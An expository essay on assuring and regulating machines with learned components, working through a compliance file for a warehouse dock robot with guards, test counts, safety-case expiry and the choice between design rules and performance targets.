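Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone gives too little assurance for anything beyond everyday risks, and that nobody understands learned components well enough to supply the rest. They recommend surrounding these components with simpler guards, ideally ones that do not use machine learning even to sense their surroundings. Guards without machine learning are possible for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, but much harder to build for a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

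They also warn that testing can't feasibly confirm that a guard and the main system fail independently. A standard would therefore have to require the manufacturer to list the causes that could disable both and show how the design deals with each.

### When an approval should lapse

A safety case can become wrong without anyone editing it. Under UL 4600, a safety argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, argues that confidence in this validity has to change over time because systems operate in changing environments.

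One way to do this is to write an expiry condition into the approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses a safety case for a language model by the standards of fields such as aviation and rail. It recommends that a safety case specify which changes in the model's version, deployment or capabilities would make it invalid. The dock robot's approval could lapse when the manufacturer retrains the network, or when the robot approaches the edge twice as often as it did in the tests.

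Manufacturers also need early signs that a claim is failing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which check lesser claims, such as that a car keeps one metre away from pedestrians. Frequent violations would prompt a review before anyone was hurt. Like near misses, these indicators would not reveal a sensor that fails without warning.

### A compliance file for the dock robot

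Suppose a separate speed limiter keeps the robot at or below 0.3 m/s on the dock. The robot approaches the edge 20 times an hour. It normally brakes at 2 m/s², but at 0.6 m/s² when its load is taller than 1.2 m. The guard is a small wheel on an arm that reaches 20 cm ahead of the robot. When the wheel drops, a separate brake slows the robot at 0.6 m/s², whatever the load. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the robot stops within 13.5 cm.

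The limits in this example are one fall in 100,000 approaches on average, and one in 10,000 in each of four conditions: a wet floor, low sun, a tall load and a dusty sensor.

| Requirement | What the maker submits | What the regulator checks | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare smoothness | Stopping distance varies smoothly with speed within each braking mode, with the physics and controller code as reasons | Stopping distances at speeds the maker did not choose | Thresholds inside the trained network |
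| List edges, modes and triggers | The dock edge, gaps beside parked trucks, the 1.2 m switch, sensor dropouts | The list against the code, incident records and the site | Anything nobody thought of |
| Test both sides | 30 runs each with loads of 1.19 m and 1.21 m | Some of the runs, repeated at a mock edge | Faults too rare to appear in 30 runs |
| Limit risk | 300,000 approaches in normal use and 30,000 staged ones in each condition, all without a fall | How the maker chose the sites and recorded the results | Risk in a narrower condition or a different mix |
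| Provide a guard | The wheel, its brake and a list of shared causes of failure | Whether the robot stops with its main sensor unplugged | Shared causes missing from the list |
| Reassess | The software version, the sites and the share of approaches in each condition | Update records and current use | Changes at a site between inspections |

The 30 runs on each side of the switch have a 96% chance of exposing a fault that appears one time in ten. By the 3/N rule, the numbers of approaches are just large enough to support the two limits with 95% confidence. Ten robots, each making 60 staged approaches an hour, could complete the tests for all four conditions in 200 hours.

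The list can also reveal hazards that testing can't fix. If a truck drives off while the robot is crossing onto it, the wheel may drop too late. The file would have to exclude loading trucks from the approved conditions or require a lock to hold the truck in place.

### Design rules or performance targets

A fixed design rule would specify the solution, such as a mechanical edge detector on every dock robot. An inspector could check it in minutes, without counting rare falls. But the rule would cover only the hazard its writers had in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. In American Automobile Association tests, existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

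A performance target would instead set the acceptable risk and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. This leaves room for better designs, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can confirm by testing that a design meets a target for very rare failures. A standard could reasonably use performance targets for harm that is frequent enough to measure, and design rules for severe harm with a simple physical cause, such as a fall from a dock.

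People also disagree about whether regulators should rely on the manufacturer's evidence or on tests by a third party. The manufacturer can see the software's internal thresholds, which an outside tester usually can't, but it also has a reason to choose tests that its product will pass. Tsipursky suggests that regulators don't need every line of code, but do need evidence that the vehicle recognises unusual situations and responds safely. As a compromise, the manufacturer could disclose each trigger, and an outside laboratory could choose the test values around it without announcing them in advance.

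Small firms need more time per machine to produce either form of evidence. In the example, 300,000 approaches take 15,000 robot-hours. A company with 50 robots that run 16 hours a day would finish in 19 days, while one with five robots would need more than six months. If the smaller company retrained its network every month, it would never complete the count for any version.

Looser limits for small firms would reduce this burden, but a driver standing below the dock is in the same danger whoever made the robot. A better option might be to let firms share test sites and buy guards that suppliers have already tested. Evidence about a guard would also still apply after an update to the network, as long as the guard, its brake and the speed limiter stayed the same.

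### Modes that nobody listed

A natural objection to a list of failure modes is that it cannot include the unknown ones, which matter most. More careful analysis makes the list longer, but no one can prove that it is complete.

A record of normal use partly answers this objection. If the robot makes 300,000 approaches in normal use without a fall, the limit of one in 100,000 applies to falls from all causes combined, including those nobody has imagined. But the limit holds only while the operating conditions and software stay the same, so it no longer applies if the warehouse installs new lights that blind the robot's sensor.

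Such a record also supports only modest predictions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. If engineers were already 95% confident that a system had no faults, n hours without a failure would make another 10n likely. A company could then release a few machines, wait, and use their record to justify a larger fleet, though early users would bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot reach that confidence in a neural network, so expanding the fleet this quickly would have to depend on a simple guard.
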